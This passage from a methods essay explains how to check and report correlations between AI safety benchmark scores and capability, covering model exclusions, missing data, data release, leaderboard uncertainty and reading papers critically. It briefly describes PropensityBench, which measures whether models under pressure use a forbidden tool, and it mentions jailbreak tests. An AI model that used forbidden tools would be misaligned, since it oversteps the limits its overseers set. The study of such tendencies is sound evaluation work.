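| Code | Find errors |
| Every specification tried | See how unusual the reported estimate is |

With only a paper's score table, a reader can check how much a correlation depends on which models were included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* prints the scores of 18 models on several tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to label recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks. In the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless sessions tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores). Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers removed one developer's models at a time,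 it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. Recalculating from the printed scores shows that the low value comes from removing OpenAI's six models and the high one from removing Meta's three.

Missing scores can matter as much as the choice of models. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, after controlling for knowledge, between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around refusals. Two more models had no AgentHarm score because they didn't complete its tool-using tasks. When the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for those two, the correlation stayed positive, between 0.46 and 0.78. But when both were given a high safety score of 0.90, the interval from resampling developers widened from [0.17, 0.97] to [−0.22, 0.90]. The wider interval includes zero, so the missing scores can determine whether the correlation is statistically significant.

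For commercial models, saved answers are more useful than instructions for rerunning the test, because a developer can change or withdraw a model. Others can repeat the analysis in *Safety, or Just Capability?* from its saved logs without access to any model. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the inference settings and random seeds, in addition to the model versions, access dates and prompts that a good registration already lists. For open models, they also recommend recording a checksum of the weights and the quantization method (how the weights are compressed).

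Other researchers use released data. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the data and code that Ren and colleagues released to check whether nine of the safety benchmarks overlapped. Many of the correlations were very low, except among three jailbreak benchmarks. Neuhof and Benjamini could compare uncertainty across subjects and prompts only because another team had published a table of right and wrong answers for each model. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with published results from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both covered.

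### When the data can't all be public

The best reason for withholding questions is that once they are online, they can end up in training data even if no developer intends to cheat. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping some questions private. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, they also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find the benchmark in their training data.

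A licence may also let researchers use questions but not republish them. Desai and colleagues included only benchmarks whose data were public and licensed for research. In safety tests, a transcript of a successful attack may be dangerous to publish.

Researchers who can't publish the test questions can still release a table of scores. They can usually also release whether each model answered each question correctly, using coded question numbers, so that others can estimate reliability without seeing the wording. For multiple-choice questions, they should leave out the letters that models chose, because the letters marked as correct would reveal the answer key. If a licence forbids republishing the questions, researchers can provide the original question numbers and a script that fetches the questions from their source.

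Outsiders still can't rescore private answers or judge whether the questions measure honesty. The researchers can help by publishing the judge's error rates for each model and a few sample questions, which they then retire from the test.

### What papers report now

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured what users want.

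These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and practice may have improved since 2024.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but typically through disclaimers. Most (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed, which gives a minor failure the same weight as a catastrophic one. Only 34% specified which risks they didn't cover. As a case study, they examined AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. It named GPT-4o as the judge but didn't fully record the settings, and it reported an 89% refusal rate without an interval.

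Neither review is about cross-model correlations, but these benchmarks supply the scores that analysts correlate. Analysts who collect published scores will therefore often have to estimate the uncertainty from the number of questions, which leaves out variation between runs and prompts.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) tested how well the order of models on public leaderboards shows which are better. The top ten entries on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified form 45 pairs. Huang counted one entry as better only if it led by at least two percentage points and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. Five pairs had a clear winner, and the result for one depended on whether each code repository counted equally. The other 39 had no clear winner. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

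In Huang's running example, two of the top entries scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. A Spearman correlation among such entries would depend partly on chance.

Changing the scoring can also change the winner. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under a GPT-4o-mini judge's labels. Huang could find this because the benchmark released both sets of labels. Two other leaderboards published only coarser records, so he could reweight groups of tasks but not estimate the uncertainty from individual tasks.

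### Reporting a safety benchmark's correlation with capability

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety evaluation, because people are bad at guessing it from a description of the benchmark.

Nobody seems to have counted how many new benchmarks follow the recommendation. Some do, but they measure capability in different ways. The MASK paper used training compute, and Petrova and Burden used Epoch AI's index. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure use a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing, used ratings from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Because the measures differ, a reader can't tell from these correlations which of the three benchmarks is closest to a capability test.

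*PropensityBench* reports a correlation of about 0.10 and describes capability and the tendency to misuse tools as "decoupled", which is too strong. Even with 27 unrelated models, the interval for a correlation of 0.10 would run from −0.29 to 0.46. User ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability, and they correlated only 0.62 with the capability score in Ren and colleagues' data. By the earlier limits for two scoring rules, if the tendency to misuse tools correlates 0.10 with the ratings, its correlation with the capability score could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.84. These limits are extremes, but they show that a single weak proxy can rule out very little.

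The recommendation also gives benchmark designers a reason to prefer a low correlation, since it makes their benchmark look distinct. But noise alone can make a correlation low. If a benchmark's true correlation with capability is 0.70 but its reliability is only 0.30, the expected measured correlation is 0.38, just under the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low. Designers should therefore report the benchmark's reliability and an interval next to the correlation. Results would be comparable if designers used a capability score that others can compute for the same models.

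### Two reports of the same result

A paper could report the running example like this:

> Language models become more honest as they become more capable (*r* = 0.50, *p* = 0.008).

The coefficient is correct, but "become" suggests that a model would change if its developer improved it, while the data come from comparing different models. The p-value is calculated as if all 27 models were unrelated. The sentence also leaves out that a model can score well on honesty by declining to answer.

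A better report takes a paragraph. This one assumes the families of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2 models used earlier:

> Among 27 models from five families, models with higher capability scores lied less often (Pearson *r* = 0.50). The 95% interval is 0.15 to 0.74 if the models are independent, but roughly −0.41 to 0.91 if we allow for similarity within families, so the data don't establish a link beyond these models. We counted declined questions as honest and used no controls, to describe the models that buyers can choose from. The 36 specifications we ran that fit this question gave estimates from 0.24 to 0.50, with a median of 0.38, so our main estimate is at the top of the range. Controlling for release date lowers it to 0.36, and counting declined questions as not honest lowers it to 0. We chose the main specification after seeing the scores. The result doesn't show that making a model more capable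 would make it more honest, since developers who spend more on capability may also spend more on honesty training.

An abstract rarely has room for all of this. A shorter version could read, "Among 27 models from five families, more capable models lied less (*r* = 0.50), but five families are too few to tell whether this holds for other models."

### Judging a paper that releases no data

Even without the data, a reader can often tell from the verbs in the abstract which question a paper addresses. "Predicts" is a claim about new models, and "improves" is usually a causal claim. The reader can then check whether the panel of models and the controls fit that claim.

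Next, the reader can count the families in the list of models. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in size with five unrelated models, 0.63 with ten, 0.44 with 20 and 0.36 with 30. If a paper has 30 models from ten families, the right threshold is usually between 0.36 and 0.63. A correlation of 0.45 in that paper would be weak evidence, whatever its p-value.

The reader should then work out what else could raise the score. R-Judge's main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the sessions are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

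$$ F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690 $$

This beats five of the 21 real models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. The choice of metric also affects the correlation with MMLU, which was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of harmless sessions that models recognised. A reader can spot the problem from the metric's definition and the share of unsafe sessions alone.

Unexplained exclusions often show up as a change in the number of models between the methods section and a result. Even a well-explained exclusion can change what a finding means. *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests 17 models that handle images as well as text, reports that one of its scores correlated 0.53 with how often models refuse. Removing two models that always refused raised this to 0.95. The paper gives both figures and the reason for the exclusion, so readers can judge for themselves, but the 0.95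 applies only to models that sometimes answer.

Finally, the reader can ask which missing analysis would be most likely to change the sign of the correlation. For a safety benchmark, a good candidate is counting refusals differently, especially if capable models refuse more or less often than weak ones. For a panel with a few large model families, a good candidate is the correlation within families, which the reader can estimate by reading scores off a scatter plot with labelled points, if the paper has one.

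A reader can easily check, at least roughly, whether a missing control variable could reverse a published correlation. The partial correlation has the opposite sign only if the product of the control's correlations with the two traits has the same sign as the original correlation and is larger in magnitude. A control that correlates equally with both traits would need a correlation above 0.71 with each to reverse a correlation of 0.50, but only about 0.45 to reverse one of 0.20. Release date could plausibly reach 0.45 in a panel of models that spans several years.

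If an analysis missing from the paper could plausibly reverse the result, the reader can ask the researchers to run it, which usually takes minutes. Until they report the outcome, the reader can cite the correlation as a description of the models in the paper.
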